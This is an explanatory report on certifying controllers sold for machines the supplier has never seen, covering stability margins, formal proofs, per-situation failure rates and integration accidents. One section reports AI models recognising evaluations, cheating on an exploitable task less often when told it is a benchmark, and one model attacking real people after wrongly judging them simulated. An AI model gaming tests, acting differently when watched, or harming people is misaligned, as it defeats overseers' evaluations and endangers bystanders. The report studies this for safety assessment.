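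A host that fails the rule may still be stable. With b = 1.5, for example, the ν-gap of 0.20 fails the rule, but the loop is stable. *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems* (2020) uses the ν-gap to group machines that could share a controller, but it states the condition as "if and only if", which is too strong.

The margin also depends on the units. The figure of 0.18 comes from counting the gain K as part of the machine, which leaves a controller with a gain of 1. In the original units, the margin of the same loop is only 0.03, and the rule guarantees stability only up to b = 1.07. A supplier that lists a margin on its data sheet therefore has to include the scaling.

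Machines that look alike can have a large ν-gap. MathWorks' documentation page *gapmetric* compares two stable machines that settle at the same value after a steady command, one with an extra lag of about an eighth of a second. Their ν-gap is 0.61. The page also compares a machine that drifts away from zero very slowly with one that returns to it very slowly. The first is unstable and the second is stable, yet their ν-gap is only 0.002, because almost any feedback overwhelms such a slow drift.

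A controller that carries over to a new machine may still perform worse there. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) gives the rule that the controller's margin on the new machine is at least its margin on the old one minus the distance between the two machines. That distance is measured with the gap metric, a close relative of the ν-gap. In a MathWorks example, a controller has a margin of 0.196 on one machine, and the second machine is 0.139 away. The rule guarantees a margin of at least 0.057 on the second machine, and the actual margin is about 0.10.

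Real vans of the same model also differ, for instance in load and tyre wear. Renganathan treats the distance as a random quantity and bounds the probability that it exceeds a threshold. An integrator could use such a bound for a whole production run if it knows how the parameters vary.

For this kind of evidence, the supplier needs one reference machine but no information about the buyer's machine. The integrator needs a linear model of its own vehicle.

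### Passivity

Passivity removes the need for a reference machine. A component is passive if it can never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has since taken in. Two passive components connected in a feedback loop are also passive as a whole, so they cannot feed a growing oscillation, and a little friction makes them settle. The supplier can show that the controller is passive and the integrator can show that the body is, each without the other's numbers.

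For the lane-keeping example, treat the product u·x as the flow of energy into the body. Under the law x′ = b·u, the energy the body takes in between two moments is

(x_end² − x_start²) / 2b

The net energy supplied to the body can never fall below −x_start²/2b, because the body can give back only the energy it had stored at the start. This makes the body passive for every positive b. The controller always pushes against the error, so it only removes energy. Without a delay, the loop is therefore stable for any gain and any actuator strength.

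This guarantee fails if there is any delay, because a late correction can push the van away from the middle of the lane, which adds energy. Passivity is most useful for fast, direct connections such as those in a robot arm, where motor torque multiplied by joint speed is a real flow of energy whatever the arm weighs.

Neither method fits a large vision-based controller. A margin calculation starts from the controller's response at each frequency, but a network that turns images into steering commands has no single such response. The same drift across the lane may produce different commands at noon and at dusk. Passivity requires a pair of signals whose product acts as energy, and no signal pairs with a camera image in this way. Engineers could calculate a margin for a linear approximation of the network in one scene, but the result would not apply to the next scene. They can still use both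 methods for the conventional control loops underneath the network, such as the one that turns the wheels to a requested angle.

### Proofs that cover a family of machines

Formal verification aims at a mathematical proof that holds for every state in a stated range. The proof needs equations for the machine, but some of the numbers in them don't need exact values. For example, a supplier might assume only that the vehicle weighs between two and four tonnes. The proof would then cover every vehicle in that range that fits the equations.

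A common tool is a Lyapunov function, a formula V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the machine moves, so that the machine must approach the target. For the lane-keeping loop without a delay, V = x² works. With K = 10, V falls at a rate of 20·b·x². If b is between 0.5 and 2, that rate is at least 10·x², so the same proof covers every vehicle with b in that range.

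Nobody can find V by hand for most neural controllers, so researchers train a second network to act as V. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, did this for machines whose parameters change during operation, such as a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. Both networks receive the machine's state x and its parameters θ, and V has to satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −k·‖x‖²

for every state in the region of interest, every permitted value of θ, and every permitted rate at which θ changes. Because the rates enter the formula linearly, the method only has to check their extreme values.

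Training begins with random combinations of state and parameters. A search then adjusts each combination towards the worst violation of the condition that it can find, and both networks learn from these counterexamples. A later stage enlarges the region from which the controller should always bring the machine back to its target. Niloy and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum with one varying parameter and a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) with three varying parameters.

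Niloy and colleagues' result is one of the more ambitious recent ones for a family of machines, but it isn't a proof. They chose a counterexample search over exact verification because it takes less computation, and they describe their evaluation as empirical. The first stage can end while up to 1% of the search's samples still violate the condition. For the quadrotor, the method tries 27 combinations of parameters to find the worst.

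The controller also needs the parameter values while it runs, and these may be hard to obtain. The helicopters that Valot and colleagues studied, for example, have no sensor for their own weight.

Researchers can prove more about simpler controllers. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which a hand-designed controller always keeps a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane within a safe set, for every value of the quadrotor's uncertain parameters within stated bounds.

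*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents the first method for proving that a particular neural network keeps a machine safe for an unlimited time. The method starts from an existing proof that the machine is safe as long as its commands stay inside a certain envelope. It derives from that proof a condition the network must meet, and a program checks the condition exhaustively. The paper applies the method to cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and steering. An envelope for cruise control depends on how hard the car can brake, so a car with weaker brakes would need a new envelope and a new check of the same network.

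The networks in this field are small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) considers controllers of 250 to 1,000 neurons for a car described by four numbers, and of 32 to 128 neurons for an aircraft's attitude, described by six. The conditions can also be narrow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes a quadrotor that tilts by no more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), in wind that changes its sideways acceleration by at most 0.003, which in metric units is about one three-thousandth of gravity.

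One way to handle larger networks is to train them to be easier to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with the mathematical object that certifies it. The method uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's outputs from limits on its inputs. The calculated limits always contain the true outputs but are often too wide, so a good controller can fail the check. A driving network that reads camera images has far more inputs than any of these examples. Zheng and colleagues report "severe scalability and specification challenges" when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models.

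A proof also applies only to the equations. If the family allows for different masses but not for liquid sloshing in a tank, a tanker doesn't belong to it, whatever its weight. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) quantifies, with a guarantee, the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that includes random variation. Engineers can then design a controller that allows for this difference. Transfer to the real machine still depends on the simulator's accuracy, and the paper leaves measurement with real-world data to future work.

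### Failure rates for each situation

Testing works for networks of any size because engineers only have to run the network and count failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that such methods scale better than formal ones, but that their conclusions depend heavily on how well the sampled conditions represent real operation. A supplier that doesn't know the setting cannot choose a representative sample, so its safety manual may have to give a separate failure rate for each situation, and the integrator can then combine these rates.

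Suppose the driving module fails on 0.0001 of demands in clear weather and on 0.01 in rain. A demand is an occasion on which the module has to act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The overall rate is the sum of the rates, each multiplied by the share of demands that occur in that weather:

| | Failures per demand | Share of demands, dry town | Share of demands, wet town |
|---|---|---|---|
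| Clear weather | 0.0001 | 95% | 70% |
| Rain | 0.01 | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall rate** | | **0.0006** | **0.0031** |

The same module in the same van fails about five times as often in the wet town as in the dry town. If the supplier had tested only in the dry town and published only the figure 0.0006, the wet town's integrator could not have worked out the higher failure rate.

Showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the supplier needs about 3/p demands without a failure, enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For a rate of 0.0001, that is about 30,000 demands. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

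These demands have to come from the situation in question. To show that the rate in rain was also below 0.0001, the supplier would need 30,000 rainy demands, and collecting them in the dry town would take about 600,000 demands in all weathers. Ten conditions with two values each, such as day or night and wet or dry, produce 1,024 situations, which would require about 31 million demands at 30,000 each.

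### CUBICS and a detector in the fog

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a contract for a learned component. Engineers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. The contract's assumptions describe how likely each situation is, and its guarantees describe how reliable the component is in each one and with what confidence.

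The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. After r successes and s failures in a situation, with no earlier information, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the measured rate and the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. If it is uncertain which situation the vehicle is in, the method splits each result between the possible situations according to their probability. For example, a failure when rain is 80% likely counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

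In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. Herd and colleagues then trained a standard object detector on a large public set of driving images and measured its recall, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
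|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector did poorly in fog at dawn or dusk, which its combined recall of 0.653 does not show. But the fog estimate is based on only 22 people, so the true recall could plausibly be from about 10% to 45%. An integrator could keep its vehicles off the road in such fog or collect more foggy images before deciding. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurred, they again got 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the combined figure.

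A recall of 0.65 does not mean that a vehicle would hit one pedestrian in three, because the vehicle has many successive images in which to detect each person. Recall also counts every labelled person equally, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a person close to the car matters more than missing a distant, half-hidden one. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster in ways the situations do not capture, such as among people in dark clothing at night.

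The method depends on correct labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved evidence from clear days into the fog group, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays fixed, and it cannot account for unlisted situations. Herd and colleagues have not yet tested it on several connected components.

### When a new body changes the rates

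Replacing the weights can account for a new setting but not a new body, because reweighting alone works only if each situation's failure rate stays the same in the new vehicle. The CUBICS experiment did not test this, since all the detector's images came from one dataset and the experiment did not move the detector to another vehicle.

Suppose the bus maker mounts the module's camera where no wiper reaches it, and the failure rate in rain rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The overall rate in the dry town is then 0.0026, more than four times the supplier's prediction of 0.0006. The bus maker's weather data are correct, and adjusting the weights would not reveal the error. Listing "rain on the lens" as a separate situation might have helped, but only if the supplier had test data for it.

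A new body can also change what counts as a failure. At 50 km/h, the van in the earlier example needs about 20 metres to stop and the bus about 28. If the module detects a pedestrian at 24 metres, the supplier would record a success for the van, but the same detection would be too late for the bus. The supplier can reduce this problem by recording the distance of each detection instead of only a pass or a fail, so each integrator can count failures using its own vehicle's stopping distance.

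The integrator can check some of the failure rates in the new body without repeating every test. In 300 rainy demands, it should expect about 3 failures if the rate is still 0.01 and about 15 if it has risen to 0.05, so a short trial would probably expose the badly placed camera. A fivefold rise in clear weather, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, would be much harder to detect, because 300 demands would most likely produce no failures at either rate. Small trials in a new body can therefore find large problems in difficult conditions, but they can't confirm the very low rates on which most of the safety case depends.

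For statistical evidence, the supplier needs to know which features of a body affect the measured rates, and to record those features with the results. Camera position and stopping distance are obvious candidates, but the supplier will not always know the others.

### Bench tests and the Volkswagen precedent

A bench test requires the least knowledge of the final body. The supplier connects the module to simulated sensors or a test rig and records its commands. The results count only if the module behaves on the bench as it would in use.

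Volkswagen deliberately broke the assumption that a controller behaves the same way in tests as in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked signals such as steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emissions controls fully on when they matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

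The engine controller received every signal that revealed the test for ordinary reasons. A driving module on a bench receives even more signals that can reveal a test. Simulated images may have unusually clean textures, a test may always begin from standstill, and recorded video does not change in response to the module's commands.

People at Volkswagen deliberately wrote the test-recognition software, so investigators could look for it in the program and question the people who wrote it. A learned module could come to behave differently on the bench without anyone intending it. If developers train it partly in simulation and partly on real roads, and penalize harsh braking only in simulation, the network may learn to brake gently whenever the images look simulated, and there would be no line of code for investigators to find. The supplier can look for such effects by varying the bench, for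 example by adding sensor noise or changing how the simulator draws the road, and checking whether the commands change.

### Models that suspect a test

According to Zheng and colleagues, developers increasingly build robots and vehicles around large language and vision models. Models of this general kind can tell from a test's content that they are being tested, though the evidence for this so far comes mainly from text-based agents that write software or use computers, not from models that control robots or vehicles.

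The UK AI Security Institute reports the highest recent figure. In tests described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

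The 96% figure measures suspicion, not a change in behaviour. A model might mention that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It might also be suspicious in real use, in which case its suspicion would not distinguish real use from a test. To learn whether a test result carries over to real use, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour in both.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of the Volkswagen case, in which test results looked better than real performance.

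Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the purpose of the test had a large effect, raising the success rate when the stated purpose was right and lowering it when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often named a wrong purpose. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose.

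A small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, found a change in the more worrying direction. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

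This result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The added line told the model that the task was a benchmark and what it measured, so it resembles their statement of purpose more than their bare announcement. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and the figures come from a single obvious trap. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that had an exploitable flaw but no such trap, so a low rate of cheating on obvious traps may be a poor guide to behavior in ordinary work.

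Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it treats a situation as a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used such methods to audit Mythos 5.2. A judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Linking awareness to choices is more informative than counting suspicions, but cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

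Mistaking a real setting for a simulation can do more harm than the opposite mistake. A vehicle controller that made this error would treat a real pedestrian as part of a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so the mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation.

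None of these experiments measures how a driving or flying controller would behave. A small network that receives an angle and a speed has far less information for recognising a test than a model that reads instructions and reasons about them in words. But a supplier whose controller is built on a large model cannot assume that bench results will hold in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. The supplier of a machine controller could do the same, but only after the controller has been installed in a body and put into use.

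## Accidents caused at integration

Some faults appear only after an integrator has connected a controller to a body. Each of the four accidents below involved a mistaken or outdated assumption about how a machine's parts or operators would behave together. Learned decision modules caused none of these accidents, but they are useful precedents because a supplier of learned controllers has to make the same kinds of assumptions about machines it has never seen.

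### Ariane 501: a number too large for its format

Less than 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The units that measured its attitude and movement had practically the same design and software as those on Ariane 4. The aviation journalist Furniss reported that the equipment had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, and the value exceeded the limit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The back-up unit shut down first, and the active unit, running identical software,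 failed for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

This calculation was used to align the units before lift-off and wasn't needed in flight. On earlier Ariane models, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and no use for the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with earlier models.

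Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

The tests missed the fault because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The supplier tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody tested them on the new trajectory. The simulations of the complete flight used software stand-ins for the units, after the project dropped a plan in 1992 to feed simulated signals to the real ones. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this decision, but saw "a definite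 risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The fault therefore first appeared in flight, although a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed it. Afterwards, the European Space Agency planned to run real trajectories through the units' electronics, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*.

The Board also noted that the units' specification listed no operating restrictions, and thought such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The car industry calls something close to this an assumption of use, and the FAA later asked developers of reusable software for something similar. If the specification had stated the limit of 32,767, an engineer could have compared it with the predicted trajectory at a desk.

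### Boeing 737 MAX: the expected pilot

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the plane's nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which responded to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

Boeing had already used a function of the same name on a military tanker, the KC-46. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX shows how much the two versions differed:

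| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | At least two | One |
| Nose-down movements | One per activation | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, raised from 0.6 during development |
| How pilots could deactivate it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

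Boeing carried over its assumptions about how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes four that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

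On that basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The House committee notes that this rating did not require redundancy, such as several sensors. The assumption about pilots therefore also supported the decision to rely on one sensor.

In the new aircraft, a single false sensor reading could move the stabiliser and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and its direct effects, not the sensor failure, so the test pilots never had to pick out the right procedure amid these warnings.

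Boeing had some warning before the aircraft entered service. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the typical response time of about 4 seconds given in Boeing's documents, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

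In airline service, the fault appeared at least one flight before the first crash. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and finished the flight trimming by hand. The captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

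Assumptions about pilots were one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The same problem could arise with a learned controller whose supplier assumes that a driver or remote operator will take over. A reaction time measured with a single warning may not hold in a host that produces five at once.

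### Uber in Tempe: two systems and one brake module

Uber had fitted its experimental driving system to Volvo XC90s, which came from the factory with automatic emergency braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

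Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems commanded braking. In this case, the assumption was in the host car, whose brake module suited a car with only one automatic system commanding the brakes.

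Uber's system did not do everything that the function it replaced had done. Because its designers were worried about false alarms, the system held back for one second if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. This gave it time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. If its permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

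The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software then switched its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of her movement, so the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It waited one second before responding, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of her movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and because the real car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when braking would have begun, at or just above the 43 mph limit of the pedestrian function's stated range.

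Both companies knew about the conflict before the crash. Uber's mistake was to remove a layer of protection and rely on the operator instead. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the lack of emergency braking would matter only on a trip that needed it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking functions available while its own system was driving, so the incompatibility was not permanent.

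Of the four accidents, this one comes closest to a failure of AI, because the software never recognised a pedestrian. However, people had designed the system to discard the record of her movement and wait one second, and had chosen to disable Volvo's braking.

### YFQ-42A: the wrong weight and balance

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported a mishap shortly after take-off from a company airport in California on 6 April 2026. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that a safety review found the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

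Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the fault was in new rather than reused software, an autopilot for hard manoeuvres that had made about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on slower, long-endurance aircraft, but that record is weak evidence of how reliable a different autopilot would be in a fighter. Even 43 flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 7% per flight.

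The new autopilot uses non-linear inversion. It contains a model of the aircraft and works backwards from the desired motion to the control movements that should produce it. If the model is wrong, the aircraft responds too strongly or too weakly.

Suppose the lane-keeping controller estimates the van's actuator strength b and divides its command by the estimate, b̂. The van then responds b/b̂ times as strongly as intended. If b·K·τ would be 1.0 with a correct estimate, the loop becomes unstable once b/b̂ exceeds 1.57, or when the estimate is below about 64% of the true value. An aircraft's weight and centre of gravity matter in a similar way, because they affect how far a given movement of the control surfaces turns the aircraft.

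General Atomics has not publicly explained how large the error was, where it came from or why earlier tests missed it, but it is clear enough that the fault lay in the autopilot's incorrect figures for the body it controlled. A controller sold for many machines would need such figures for each machine, updated whenever its fuel, cargo or equipment changed.

### How often faults lie at interfaces

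Four accidents cannot show how common integration faults are. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that their effects were potentially significant or catastrophic.

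About half of these (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software did not do what its functional requirements specified. The rest were omitted operations, wrong conditions or limits, and interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with other parts of the system. Interface faults in this narrow sense therefore made up at most about half of the total.

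Lutz found that safety-related interface faults on Voyager and Galileo came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, and rarely from within a team. Software developers often lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved. Communication may be harder for a separately sold controller than it was for teams working on the same spacecraft, because the controller's supplier and integrator are separate companies and each may have trade secrets to protect.

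Lutz also found that 73% of faults in conditions and limits were safety-related. Integrators often have to set such values themselves, as the wheel loader's makers did with the time limit for its arm controller.

Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Errors originated in the following places:

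| Origin of the error | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Code or logic | 58% |
| Configurable data | 16% |
| Unexpected sensor input | 15% |
| Commands from operators | 11% |

In 42% of incidents, the error came from data, sensors or commands, all of which can change when a controller moves to a new host. This figure only approximates the share of integration faults. The other 58% includes some, such as Ariane 501, which Prokop classes as a coding error although the code had worked on Ariane 4. The 42% may also include other faults, because an operator can send a wrong command to a correctly integrated machine.

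In 85% of Prokop's incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a host that checks only whether its controller is still running would miss most failures of this kind. Forty percent involved missing code, usually because nobody had anticipated the situation, and tests based on the written requirements are unlikely to find such gaps. The incidents are those NASA teams could document, not a random sample, and some of the classifications are subjective. Both studies mostly concern spacecraft, so their percentages may not apply to cars or robots.

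### Six kinds of fault and the cheapest test for each

An integrator can look for faults in four ways. In an interface review, engineers from both sides compare their written descriptions of what passes between controller and host. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect the real controller computer to a simulated machine that responds to its commands. A restricted trial uses the real machine, or a full simulator with ordinary operators, under limited conditions. Field monitoring collects records from machines in service. A review usually costs least, while field monitoring may reveal a fault only after people have been exposed to it.

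The table matches these methods to six kinds of fault. The examples for timing, units and operating modes come from Prokop's list.

| Kind of fault | Example | Cheapest test likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Value range | Ariane 501: a value exceeded the 16-bit limit | Interface review if the limit is in writing, otherwise a hardware-in-the-loop test |
| Timing | F-22 fighter, 1992: software did not compensate for pilot-induced oscillation when there was a lag | Hardware-in-the-loop test |
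| Units and frames of reference | Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: metric and imperial units confused | Interface review |
| Missing or duplicated host functions | Uber: two systems could command the brakes, so one was off | Interface review |
| Operating modes | SOHO spacecraft: software used data from a gyroscope without power | Hardware-in-the-loop test that goes through every change of mode |
| Expected human response | 737 MAX: pilots faced several alerts at once | Restricted trial with ordinary operators and every alert |

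The categories overlap. The Ariane 501 failure was also an operating-mode fault, because a function meant for the launch pad was still running in flight. The YFQ-42A accident could belong in more than one row, since a wrong weight can come from mixed-up units or an outdated figure.

Reviewers find only what somebody has written down or what they think to ask about. When F-22s first deployed overseas in 2007, their software failed at the international date line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about it, and suggests that a test resembling the real flight would have been a better way to find the problem. A review also has to lead to a decision. Uber and Volvo had identified the conflict between their systems, but a useful review entry would also have specified what would do the emergency braking while Volvo's system was off.

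Hardware-in-the-loop tests depend on the accuracy of the simulated machine. If engineers enter the same wrong weight in the autopilot and the simulator, the test will pass. Weighing the aircraft is cheaper and would reveal the error. Short tests can also miss errors that grow with running time. In 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an incoming missile because of a rounding error of this kind, and 28 soldiers died.

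Value-range faults may be harder to notice in a learned controller than in Ariane's software. The conversion in Ariane's software produced an error that the computer detected, but a neural network that receives a speed far outside its training data will normally still produce a command in the right format, with no error message. Test engineers therefore have to compare the machine's behaviour with what it should have done, rather than rely on the software to report a fault.

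Field monitoring of human behaviour can be cheap if the equipment is already installed. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator. The NTSB analysed the recording from the crash trip and found that the operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. By checking such recordings regularly, Uber could have found that operators were not watching the road in the way its safety plan assumed they would.

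Monitoring is also necessary because some requirements become apparent only in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) found in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated embedded systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. When a controller runs in several hosts, one integrator may discover a requirement that applies to every host, as the Lion Air crew did when they landed safely with a fault that the next crew would face.

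## What happens when a learned controller is moved to another body

These accidents came from wrong assumptions that engineers could have written down, such as a limit of 32,767 or an aircraft's weight. A learned controller also depends on assumptions about its body, but they are in its learned parameters, and nobody has listed them. Researchers look for them by changing one feature of the machine, or moving the controller to a different machine, and counting how often the controller still completes its task.

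Most of these experiments use robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs motor commands. Developers train it largely on demonstrations, which are recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

### From a camera image to a moving joint

Suppose a user tells a two-armed robot to put a cup on a shelf. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence turns such a request into movement. The body matters at almost every step:

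1. One camera faces forward and another sits on each wrist. In training, the network has linked positions in the image to movements of the arm, so moving a camera breaks that link.
2. The network also receives the angle of every joint. An unusual starting pose produces angles that were rare in training.
3. A line of text states the task and the command format, which is either target joint angles or target positions for the hand.
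4. The network computes a "chunk" of 50 commands at once. This takes time, so the images are slightly out of date when the robot starts to move.
5. If the commands are hand positions, software converts them into joint angles using the arm's geometry.
6. The robot carries out the commands at its control rate. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, but its UR5e arms take 20, so a full chunk would last 1 second on most robots and 2.5 seconds on a UR5e.
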